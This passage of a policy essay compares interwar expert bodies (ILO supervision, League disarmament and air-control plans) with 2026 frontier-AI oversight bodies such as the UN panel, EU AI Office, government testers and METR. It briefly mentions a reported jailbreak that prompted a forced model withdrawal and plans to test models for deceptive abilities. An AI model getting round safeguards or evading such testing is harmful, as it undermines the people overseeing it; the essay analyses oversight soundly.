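At first, the annual reports from states that had ratified conventions went to the conference, in full and then in summary. According to *General Surveys*, a timeline of the ILO's supervision, delegates could not make much use of them. A full conference is poorly suited to comparing dozens of labour codes with the conventions each government had ratified.

In 1926 the conference divided the work of reviewing countries' reports between two committees. The ILO's *The Standards Initiative* (2016) traces how they developed. The first, made up of independent experts, read each report, compared the country's laws with the convention, and noted gaps or differences of interpretation. Its findings went to the director and then to the second, a conference committee of government, employer and worker delegates, where the government could explain itself in writing or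 in person.

The experts' formal position was weak. They had no judicial authority and no power to interpret conventions, and the Governing Body renewed their mandate one year at a time. But at their first session they made observations on 70 of 180 reports, so they were evidently willing to criticize.

The conference committee explained in 1939 that it needed both stages because the experts could normally judge only the documents that governments sent, while the delegates were better placed to find out what happened in practice. If a government reported that its new law limited women's night work, an expert could confirm that the wording was right, but a trade unionist from that country might know that no inspector had ever visited the mills. By contrast, when the Mandates Commission questioned South Africa's officials about the Bondelswarts, nobody present could contradict them from experience.

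The system still depended heavily on written reports. According to a review prepared for the 1944 conference, it gave a fairly reliable picture of whether national laws matched the conventions, but not of whether anyone enforced them. Between the first session and 1939, the committee grew from 8 experts to 13 and the number of reports from 180 to 600, so each expert's share doubled from about 23 to 46. The treaty allowed economic measures against a state that broke a convention it had ratified, but only after a formal inquiry, and no state faced them between the wars. The ILO relied instead on embarrassment, and it still does. Each year the conference committee picks a few of the experts' observations and asks the governments concerned to answer, according to *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations*, an encyclopedia entry on the system.

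### Who speaks for the workers?

Governments had to choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with their country's most representative organizations. This assumed that the organizations were free, which they were not in Fascist Italy.

At the 1923 conference, the French workers' delegate, Léon Jouhaux, protested that his Italian counterpart belonged to a Fascist body that included employers as well as workers. The New Zealand Times' *Labour Conference* (1923) reported that Fascists in the public gallery shouted until the police removed them. The conference accepted the Italian's credentials by 63 votes to 17. Rejecting a delegate required a two-thirds majority, so the protesters had little chance without support from governments, which were reluctant to give it. Hansard's record for 30 June 1926 shows that British government delegates had voted to admit the Italian workers'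 delegate in 1925 and at both 1926 sessions. When an MP asked whether Italian workers had chosen him, the Speaker ruled that this concerned "the internal affairs of another Government".

By 1927 the United Press Association was calling the protest "the annual attack". That year Jouhaux and a Belgian colleague said that the Italian delegate, Edmondo Rossoni, spoke only for Fascists. Rossoni replied by attacking socialism.

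Jouhaux was surely right about Italy. Once a government controls the unions it also controls the workers' delegate, so Mussolini had at least three of Italy's four votes. The rule meant to give workers a voice had made this capture possible. But if the conference had started judging which unions were genuine, it would have had to judge many governments, and it might have driven Italy away over one vote in more than a hundred. In June 1933 Robert Ley, who ran the Nazi organization that had replaced the unions, arrived as the German workers' delegate, met the same protests and went home. Germany announced its withdrawal from the ILO later that year. The Soviet Union raised a different problem by sending an employers' delegate when it had no private employers, and the conference referred the question to the Governing Body.

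The larger objection is that most of the world's workers belonged to no union and so had no part in choosing the workers' delegates. Tripartism served men in factories, mines and ports much better than it served servants, peasants and women working at home. Anyone who wants to give the public seats in AI oversight will likewise have to decide who represents people who have not organized.

Workers in the colonies had even less say. More than half of the delegations at the first conference came from outside Europe, but only three of the twelve governments it put on the Governing Body were non-European (Argentina, Canada and Japan). India was a member from the start and sent its own workers' delegate, though under a government that Britain controlled. Most colonies had no delegates. Their rulers had promised to apply the conventions they ratified to their colonies, except where local conditions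 made this impossible or required changes, and the rulers decided when those exceptions applied. In 1930 the ILO adopted a convention against forced labour, after preparatory work by a committee made up largely of people with colonial experience. The convention required states to end forced labour "within the shortest possible period" but allowed it for public purposes in the meantime. On colonial labour, the ILO therefore worked much like the Mandates Commission, with experts from the ruling countries deciding what was reasonable for people who were not present.

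### The United States joins

The commission of 1919 had kept membership of the ILO separate from membership of the League, mainly because it wanted Germany and Japan in the ILO whatever happened in the League. The first conference, held in Washington that autumn, voted to admit Germany, seven years before the League did. Congress had allowed the meeting on condition that it did not commit the United States to anything, and the organizers found offices only with the help of the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Franklin Roosevelt.

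The United States joined the ILO in August 1934, under Roosevelt. Congress approved membership by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house, and specified that the country accepted no obligations under the League's Covenant. Roosevelt's administration was raising labour standards at home and had a reason to want foreign competitors to do the same. The ILO's weakness also made it easy to join. As a federal state, the United States could treat many conventions as recommendations, and by the time war broke out it had ratified only a handful, all about seafarers.

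American membership mattered more than the ratifications. John Winant, a former governor of New Hampshire, became director in 1939. After the fall of France he moved a small staff to Montreal, the United States having declined to take them. Viple credits this move with saving the organization and traces it to the independence that Thomas had won in the 1920s. But Thomas had died in 1932, and having the United States as a member, powerful and outside the League, probably helped at least as much. In 1944 delegates met in Philadelphia and adopted a new statement of aims, in which they claimed a say for the ILO in economic and financial policy as well as labour law. Two years later, as the League closed, the ILO became the first specialized agency of the United Nations, and its worker and employer delegates kept their votes.

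## Disarmament and the control of aircraft

Governments gave the League's disarmament experts much less freedom than its labour or health experts because bad advice on disarmament was harder to undo. A government that regretted following the ILO's advice could repeal a law, but if it scrapped its bombers on the advice of experts, it might lose a war before it could correct the mistake. Governments replaced the most independent disarmament committee after less than four years and took over its work themselves.

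### Officers and civilians

The Covenant required a commission to advise the League on armaments, and in May 1920 the Council set up the Permanent Advisory Commission. Each government on the Council sent serving officers, who followed its instructions. Hansard (1920) lists the British members as an admiral, a brigadier-general and an air officer, Group Captain P. R. C. Groves. These officers were experts on weapons, but their careers depended on the forces they might have to recommend cutting. The delegates of the opium monopolies on the League's first drug committee had much the same conflict of interest.

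The Assembly wanted people from outside the armed forces to study the question too. In 1921 the Council created the Temporary Mixed Commission, which combined some of the officers with politicians, members of the League's economic and financial committees, and employers and workers from the ILO's Governing Body. The civilians served as individuals.

They sometimes acted in national groups rather than as individuals. The League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) lists statements that several members attached when the commission finished its main proposal that year. Three Italians signed one together, three Frenchmen another and two Spaniards a third. Léon Jouhaux, the French trade unionist who protested against Fascist delegates at the ILO, wrote his own. On a question of national defence, most of these members apparently found it natural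 to side with their compatriots, whether or not anyone had told them to.

### Lord Esher's ratios

In February 1922 Lord Esher, a British member who had helped to reorganize the British army before the war, proposed limiting armies by ratio. Five naval powers had just agreed in Washington to limit their battleships in this way. Esher's unit was 30,000 regular soldiers stationed at home, excluding troops in the colonies. France would have six units, or 180,000 men, Italy and Poland four each, and Britain three.

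Military experts attacked Esher's plan, with some justice. Suppose two countries each keep 90,000 soldiers. One drafts 90,000 young men every year and sends them home after twelve months, so after ten years it can call up 900,000 trained men. The other employs professionals for twelve years and replaces about 7,500 of them a year, so after ten years it has about 75,000 trained men in civilian life. Esher's ratio would treat the two armies as equal. The Treaty of Versailles had addressed this problem by making Germany's ordinary soldiers serve for twelve years, as well as limiting its army to 100,000 men.

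More fundamentally, no calculation could show why Poland deserved four units and Britain three. The drug-control bodies could ask a country how much morphine its patients needed, and the answer did not change when a neighbour bought more. But a country's need for soldiers depends largely on how many its neighbours have and what it thinks they will do with them. Esher had offered a technical formula for a political judgement, and by that autumn the League was trying another approach.

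### The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance

France and its allies said they could not disarm until someone guaranteed their safety. The new approach was to offer the guarantee and the disarmament in the same treaty. Lord Robert Cecil, a British Conservative who had helped to create the League, wrote one draft, and a French officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Réquin, wrote another. The commission combined them in August 1923. The treaty would have worked as follows:

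1. Each member would tell the Council how far it could cut its forces, given the protection the treaty offered. Once governments had approved a general plan, they would have two years to carry out their cuts.
2. If someone attacked a member that had made its cuts, the Council would have four days to name the aggressor. The states at war could not vote.
3. The Council could impose economic sanctions, say which forces it wanted from each member, and appoint a commander-in-chief if the victim agreed.
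4. No member would have to send forces to fight on another continent.
5. The aggressor would pay for the war, up to the limit of what it could afford.

Groups of members could also sign defensive agreements among themselves and act on them at once. The Italian members rejected this part, and the commission adopted the text only by a majority.

The commission had asked governments for their views, changed its draft in response and sent both earlier versions to the officers of the Permanent Advisory Commission. It declared itself "absolutely convinced" that adopting the treaty would be a decisive step towards ending war. But consulting governments did not commit them to accepting the treaty. France and several of its allies accepted it in principle, while Britain's Labour government rejected it in July 1924. The British thought the guarantee too uncertain to justify real cuts, feared that the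 defensive agreements would revive the old alliances, and did not want the Council to direct their forces. The United States, the Soviet Union and Germany also declined.

The British objections were reasonable. The four-day rule assumed that the Council could quickly agree on who had started a war. If it could not, a country that had disarmed would face its attacker alone. The treaty would also have placed a heavy burden on Britain, whose navy was the obvious means of enforcing any sanctions. The Geneva Protocol of 1924, a second attempt, added compulsory arbitration of disputes, but Britain's next government rejected it too.

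### Governments take the work back

The League wound up the Temporary Mixed Commission in 1924. The following year the Council set up a Preparatory Commission, made up of government delegates, to plan a world disarmament conference. The Permanent Advisory Commission and a joint commission drawn from other League bodies were originally meant to advise it. But as the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, explained in Hansard (1927), states outside the League had no seats on those bodies, so two new sub-commissions advised it instead.

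An advantage of the new arrangement was that the United States, Germany and later the Soviet Union took part, and no disarmament plan could succeed without them. A delegate's agreement also meant more than Cecil's, because delegates spoke for their governments. But anything a major power disliked tended to be dropped. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), which took almost five years to prepare, would have bound its parties to limit their armaments and, "so far as possible", to reduce them, but it left the numbers blank for the conference to fill in.

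The delegates did agree unanimously on a Permanent Disarmament Commission to supervise the convention, the United Press Association reported that November in *Permanent Body to Control Arms*. Governments would appoint its members, but the members would not represent them. On paper, this was the kind of insulated body that the drug conventions had created. At the same meeting, the delegates voted 23 to 1, with only the Soviet delegate objecting, for an American clause that let a country depart from the convention when its national security was in danger. The commission's experts could have reported that a country had broken its limits, but the country could have answered that its security required it to do so.

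### Airliners as bombers

Aircraft made disarmament harder still, because countries had good peaceful reasons to build them. Governments had found it easier to restrict air attack before aircraft were much use. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, a 1920 article in an American law journal, recalls that the Hague conference of 1899 proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Governments agreed partly because aviation was undeveloped, and the ban expired in 1905.

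After leaving the Permanent Advisory Commission, Groves predicted in a series of articles for *The Times* in March 1922 that the next war would begin with thousands of bombers attacking cities to break civilian morale. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces how this idea of a "knock-out blow" spread in Britain. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through".

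An airliner that could carry a ton of passengers and luggage to a foreign capital could carry roughly a ton of bombs there. Abolishing air forces would make this problem worse. Suppose country A has 300 bombers and 50 airliners, and country B has 200 bombers and 150 airliners. If both abolish their air forces, A goes from having more bombers than B to having a third as many airliners, with no fighters to shoot B's down. Germany was the example people had in mind, because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it an air force but its airline, Lufthansa, was one of Europe's largest.

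The danger came partly from policy. Groves himself wanted Britain to subsidize its airlines so that it would have the basis of a large bomber fleet when war came.

### An air force for the League

The world disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, with delegates from about sixty countries. France proposed putting bombers and civil aviation at the League's disposal, according to the League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932). Spain also supported international control, and Denmark wanted a study of the options. Supporters argued that if an international body ran the airlines, no country could turn airliners into bombers. They also argued that engineers could go on improving aircraft, which strict limits on size or power would have prevented.

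Writers and campaigners worked out the details of a League air force. Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician and scholar, published the most influential plan in 1934. He proposed a force of about a thousand aircraft to protect Europe, at a cost of up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries then spent on their air forces. Its chief would come from a small country such as Sweden, and its bases would be in smaller countries so that no great power could seize them. The force would buy aircraft from factories around the world. Its crews would owe loyalty only to the League, which would pay them well.

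These rules of insulation were careful, but the funding was a weak point. Noel-Baker would have divided the cost among governments as the League divided its ordinary budget. That budget was far smaller, and some members were already behind on their shares.

Noel-Baker wanted only fighters because he thought they could easily defeat converted airliners once national air forces were gone. If an aggressor kept bombing cities anyway, he expected the League to convert the world's airliners into bombers, which his plan was meant to prevent, and bomb the aggressor's cities in return.

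A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin proposed a rival plan, in which a company called World Airways would own all civil aircraft and airfields and sell shares through post offices. It could not insure its property against war, so ordinary shareholders would lose money if a war broke out anywhere. No country could supply more than a tenth of the company's staff.

Support for an international air police crossed party lines. The Labour Party promised one in its 1935 manifesto, and in 1936 Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, the main group campaigning for one. Opponents mostly objected on grounds of sovereignty. The military writer J. F. C. Fuller had compared a nation that relied on an international police force to a "kept-woman". J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, made the more useful argument that no country would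 let the League decide questions of war and peace, and that the League would have to become a kind of super-state before it could have an air force. Lord Davies, who founded the New Commonwealth, replied that members had already given up most of their right to go to war by signing the Covenant. He was right about the text, but the Covenant had left each government in command of its own forces.

### Why people believed in it

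In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi places these plans in a wider movement he calls "technological internationalism." Its supporters believed that powerful new machines both required a new world organization, run by technical experts, and made one possible. They thought airliners would bind countries together through trade while an international air force kept the peace. Zaidi finds the same belief in plans to control atomic energy after 1945.

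Holman explains the enthusiasm as a mixture of liberal faith in international law and fear of the knock-out blow. Zaidi gives fear less weight, arguing in the aviation chapter of *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that the British proposals also reflected national enthusiasm for flying and confidence in British air power. There is evidence for both views. Noel-Baker's underground hangars and interceptors make little sense without the fear of bombing, but that fear alone is unlikely to have led anyone to design a worldwide airline with shares sold at the post office.

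Zaidi also argues that supporters took some of their confidence from the empires, where aircraft seemed to control large territories cheaply. Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, suggested in 1934 that an international air force could take over "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation". The Royal Air Force was already bombing people in Iraq for this purpose. People in those areas would have had no more say under an international force than under a British one.

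*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay that covers Zaidi's book, notes that many early plans for a global force meant putting one country's forces, usually those of the planner's own country, under an international flag. Even *The Economist*, which called the case for international control "overwhelming" in February 1933, was wary of French ambitions.

### What the technical committees found

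The conference asked its Air Commission which aircraft were most suited to attack, so that governments could ban those first. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the commission resolved in May 1932 that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, and that this did not rule out defensive uses. Though true, this gave governments almost no help in deciding which aircraft to ban first. The commission had just rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive and abolish or internationalize it. Germany was not allowed military aircraft, so it had nothing to lose by the motion.

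In July the conference declared against aerial bombing and asked how to enforce a ban. The measures it had in mind included limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft, full publicity for civil aircraft, and an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded the limits (League of Nations, 1932). By then the technical work had shown that converting civil aircraft to military use was a real danger, but had not settled how serious it was. Experts who met in Brussels in 1927 had advised governments not to require military features in civil aircraft, and the draft convention of 1930 included a promise not to do so. But a large airliner could carry bombs even if nobody had designed it to, and how quickly a country could convert a fleet depended on equipment and training that were easy to hide.

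The discussion became more political in 1933. In February Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, said that unregulated air development would "bring stark tragedy in its train" and that abolishing air forces required international control of airlines. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, answered that geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable for the United States, according to *International Control*, a British Official Wireless report. On 3 April the United States, Canada, Argentina and Japan declared international control unacceptable outside Europe, as the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, later told Parliament (Hansard, 1934).

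In a debate that May, reported in *Aerial Bombing*, the American delegate wanted a total ban on bombing, but Britain wanted its own exception. Eden defended bombing "unruly tribes", saying that it saved the lives of troops and that a warning was usually enough. Britain offered to name the regions where it would keep the right to bomb.

### Three explanations for the failure

Germany left the conference and the League in October 1933, nine months after Adolf Hitler came to power. The conference faded out the following year. In June 1935, an MP asked about reviving the air plan, and Eden replied that this would serve no useful purpose without a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

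The dates don't support Germany's withdrawal as the original cause of failure, though it certainly destroyed any hope of a revival. Noel-Baker's small force made sense only if Europe had no national air forces left to fight. By 1937 L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore who still supported the idea, thought an international force would need some 3,000 aircraft, because Germany and Italy clearly would not join. But the Air Commission had held its last meeting on 17 March 1933, according to Hansard (1936), seven months before Germany left, and the American objections also came before the withdrawal. An explanation that started with Hitler's appointment in January would be stronger, since the French had good reason to doubt his promises well before October.

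The Air Commission's failure to separate offensive from defensive aircraft gives the technical explanation some support, as does the difficulty of knowing how fast a country could convert its airliners. But airliners were large, fairly few and easy to count, and drug officials were already tracking morphine, which is far easier to smuggle. International ownership was also meant to spare inspectors the hardest question, how a government intended to use its airliners, because the government would not control them. No technical committee had the chance to test this, so verification may have been harder than supporters thought, but nobody showed that it was impossible.

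Rivalry between the powers is the best-supported explanation. Their technical positions closely matched their interests. France, which had a strong air force and feared Germany, wanted a League force. Germany attacked military aviation, which it lacked, but according to a British MP who raised the matter in 1935, it had opposed internationalizing civil aviation, in which it was strong (Hansard, 1935). Britain wanted to abolish the bombers that threatened London and keep those it used in the colonies. The United States, protected by two oceans, saw little reason to give up control of its airlines. Some of these positions were sincere, and geography is a legitimate concern. But better evidence about converting airliners into bombers would probably not have changed them. The technical uncertainty mattered mostly because it gave each government a respectable reason to refuse.

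### The air rules that worked

International experts successfully regulated civil flying throughout these years. A convention signed in Paris in October 1919 created the International Commission for Air Navigation, which was made up of government representatives and formally linked to the League. It maintained common rules on pilots' licences, airworthiness certificates, registration marks, lights, signals and maps.

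The commission could change most of these technical rules by a three-quarters majority, and the change bound every member without a new treaty. If it altered the lights an aircraft had to show at night, even a country that had voted against the change had to apply it. Few League committees had comparable power. About thirty countries belonged to the commission by the mid-1930s, although the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union stayed out.

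Governments accepted majority rule here because the convention's first article protected their main interest by recognizing each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. They also benefited from the rules every day, because an airline could fly abroad only if other countries recognized its pilots and aircraft. Changes to rules such as those on navigation lights did not make any country easier to invade.

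The League's own work on air transport was similarly uncontroversial. In July 1930, a committee that included the head of the Swiss air office, a Geneva law professor and the director of a Yugoslav airline met and discussed the economics of air travel (League of Nations, 1930). Chesterman points out that the grand plans for aviation failed, but more modest oversight of civil flying survived. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments agreed to create in 1944, took over the Paris commission's work.

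The civil rules produced some of the information the disarmament conference needed. Every member of the Paris convention kept a register of its civil aircraft and exchanged it with the others. The registers listed each airliner's owner, but the conference could not tell from them what the aircraft would carry in a war.

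## AI oversight bodies in 2026 and who can overrule them

Governments began setting up expert bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in 2023. By December 2026 these bodies ranged from a United Nations panel of scientists to testing institutes inside government departments, and private groups were also testing models. Most of these bodies could not compel companies to do anything. The European Union's AI Office can compel companies, but it is part of the EU's executive. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that a President may dismiss the members of a regulator with such power, even if Congress has protected them by law.

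### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Governments then discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General chose 40, with no more than two of any nationality. The earlier consensus had gone by the time the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, although the panel has no power to set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

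Governments had already argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

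The member governments of the UN's climate panel help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. This process is slow and has become more difficult as climate politics has hardened, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it. No government has to approve what the AI panel writes, so the panel can be blunter, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

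Both sides agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial and professional interests. Readers can use these disclosures to judge whose work to treat with caution, but disclosure does not stop an employer from punishing a member for an unwelcome finding. The drug convention of 1925 dealt with a similar problem by barring anyone whose post made them directly dependent on a government. A similar ban on company employees would have kept some of the people who know the most about frontier models off the UN panel.

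Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role to logistics, and Oweke says they were unwilling to give the job to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first report on 1 July. In the announcement by the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio added that science could not currently guarantee that more capable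 AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

The UN had planned to present the panel's first annual report that month, but the panel called this one preliminary. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the full report should be ready in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. Even a yearly cycle is fast for such a body, since the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. The AI panel needs to work quickly because its subject changes quickly, but this leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes. The panel only reviews existing research and does not test models itself, so it depends on what companies and outside evaluators choose to publish.

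### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office does most of the enforcement work. Companies have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

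The Commission can demand documents from a company. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

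These powers make the AI Office the strongest of the bodies that oversee frontier AI, but it has little insulation from the Commission's politics. Its staff are Commission officials, and the commissioners above them also handle trade and industry. If the United States threatened tariffs over the treatment of an American AI company, the people weighing the safety case would also have to consider European exporters. The AI Act does provide for a separate panel of scientists, independent of AI companies, who can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office to a dangerous model, but they cannot decide the outcome.

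A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds vote, so it is unlikely to do this over one bad decision about AI.

### Government testers in London and Washington

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both began in 2023 as "AI safety institutes", and their governments renamed them in 2025. Their specialists test whether models could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies give them access by agreement, often before a model's release, but neither body can stop a release itself.

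The British institute is part of a government department and answers to ministers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, as Andrew Freedman explains in the opinion article *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, sees CAISI's job as scientific, measuring what models can do and informing the officials who make decisions.

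An episode in June 2026 shows how little this division of labour may restrain those officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to a reader's comment on Freedman's article, the trigger was a single reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and already known, while the administration said the company had refused a safety request. They never settled the disagreement in public, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had justified forcing the withdrawal.

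### METR and other private evaluators

Private groups also test frontier models. One of the best known is METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It relies mainly on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits.

No minister or president can dismiss METR's staff, but a company can decline to work with them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, says that companies usually grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may therefore worry about getting access to the next model. This can lead to capture even when the company pays nothing, and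 it would be hard to detect because the evaluator might only soften a few sentences.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who appoints its members or staff | Who can remove them | Who pays | What it can examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No published procedure; members serve three-year terms | UN system | Existing research | Publish assessments |
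| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission, under staff rules | EU budget | Documents and models, by law | Investigate; the Commission can restrict models and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government, under staff rules | UK government | Models that companies agree to share | Test, publish and advise ministers |
| US CAISI | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department, under staff rules | US government | Models that companies agree to share | Test, publish and advise officials |
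| METR | Its own board and managers | Its own board and managers | Mainly donors | Models that companies agree to share | Test, and publish what its agreements allow |

The UN panel and METR, the two bodies that politicians would find hardest to control, can only publish, while the body with legal powers works directly for politicians. This is partly because elected governments are reluctant to let people they cannot replace take a product off the market, and many voters would probably share that reluctance.

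Access to models matters almost as much as power. If an evaluator found that a model could plan a cyberattack and the company then refused to share the next version, the British institute, CAISI and METR could only complain, but the European Commission could demand the model and fine the company. The Commission's legal right covers only models on the European market, so it may not be able to act against a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use elsewhere.

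### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, the United States had a standard design for powerful, independent regulators. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It has five members with seven-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. Congress allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly legislative and judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the President as executive officials did.

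In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the statutory grounds for removal, and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

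In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who cannot use it without help. If he cannot dismiss the people who use it for him, he cannot fairly answer for what they do, and voters do not know whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that insulated agencies escape politics. He thought that protecting them from the President often just makes them more dependent on Congress and does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance".

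This is an argument for input legitimacy, in which voters control regulators through the President they elect. Slaughter argued the opposite in an interview quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), saying that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts". Trump has left the FTC's two Democratic seats empty, so only Republicans remain. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that an FTC statement on AI closely follows the administration's agenda and asserts that the FTC Act could override some state AI laws, although the act does not expressly say so. The remaining commissioners may sincerely hold that view, but they also know that the President can dismiss them.

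### What the ruling means for an AI regulator

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices called the FTC executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. A strong AI regulator would probably need all three powers. Suppose Congress created a commission of five AI experts with seven-year terms. The commission might write a rule limiting how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon, decide that a new model breaks the rule, and ask a court to penalize its developer. Under the decision, the President could dismiss all five experts just before they ruled on the model.

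Members of a body that only tests models and publishes the results may be safer from dismissal. The justices noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished "investigative and informative" work from the power to sue. They did not decide whether Congress can protect the members of such a body from dismissal. If it can, an American AI institute could legally be well insulated as long as it had little power over companies.

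The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress could also require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members at each decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, for instance, the three members from the President's party would have to persuade at least one of the others.

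These rules can only stop a commission from acting. If the President dismissed the two opposition members and left their seats empty, the remaining three could not make any decisions. Companies would then be unable to release any model if Congress had required the commission's approval for each release, but they could release every model if Congress had allowed releases unless the commission objected.

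### The Federal Reserve exception

On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the justices reached a different result for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports a five-to-four vote. The majority held that Congress may protect governors from dismissal without cause, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She kept her post while the case continued, but the justices did not decide whether Trump could remove her.

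The majority relied on the history of two national banks, created by Congress in 1791 and 1816, that influenced the currency without full presidential control. It saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exemption.

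The practical case for an independent central bank is that a president facing an election may want lower interest rates than the economy can bear. A president may similarly want a popular or profitable AI model released before testing is finished. But the legal exception for the Federal Reserve rests mainly on the history of the early banks, and no eighteenth-century institution did anything much like testing AI models. Supporters of an independent AI regulator would therefore probably lose if they relied on the Federal Reserve's example.

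### Private bodies under public supervision

Freedman thinks the ruling helps show where independence belongs. He would have elected governments make the political choices, such as how much risk to accept and when to halt a model. Competing private testers would measure the models and report to CAISI, and a tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills for independent verification of this general kind. Under Freedman's proposal, the President could not dismiss the testers, but the government could still pressure them if CAISI or another part of the executive controlled accreditation. Freedman concedes that accreditation could become a rubber stamp.

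A more ambitious plan would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator. A writer in Lawfare proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says he wanted a board of independent technical experts, funded by the industry and supervised by the government.

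Companies would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required before a company could release a model in the United States.

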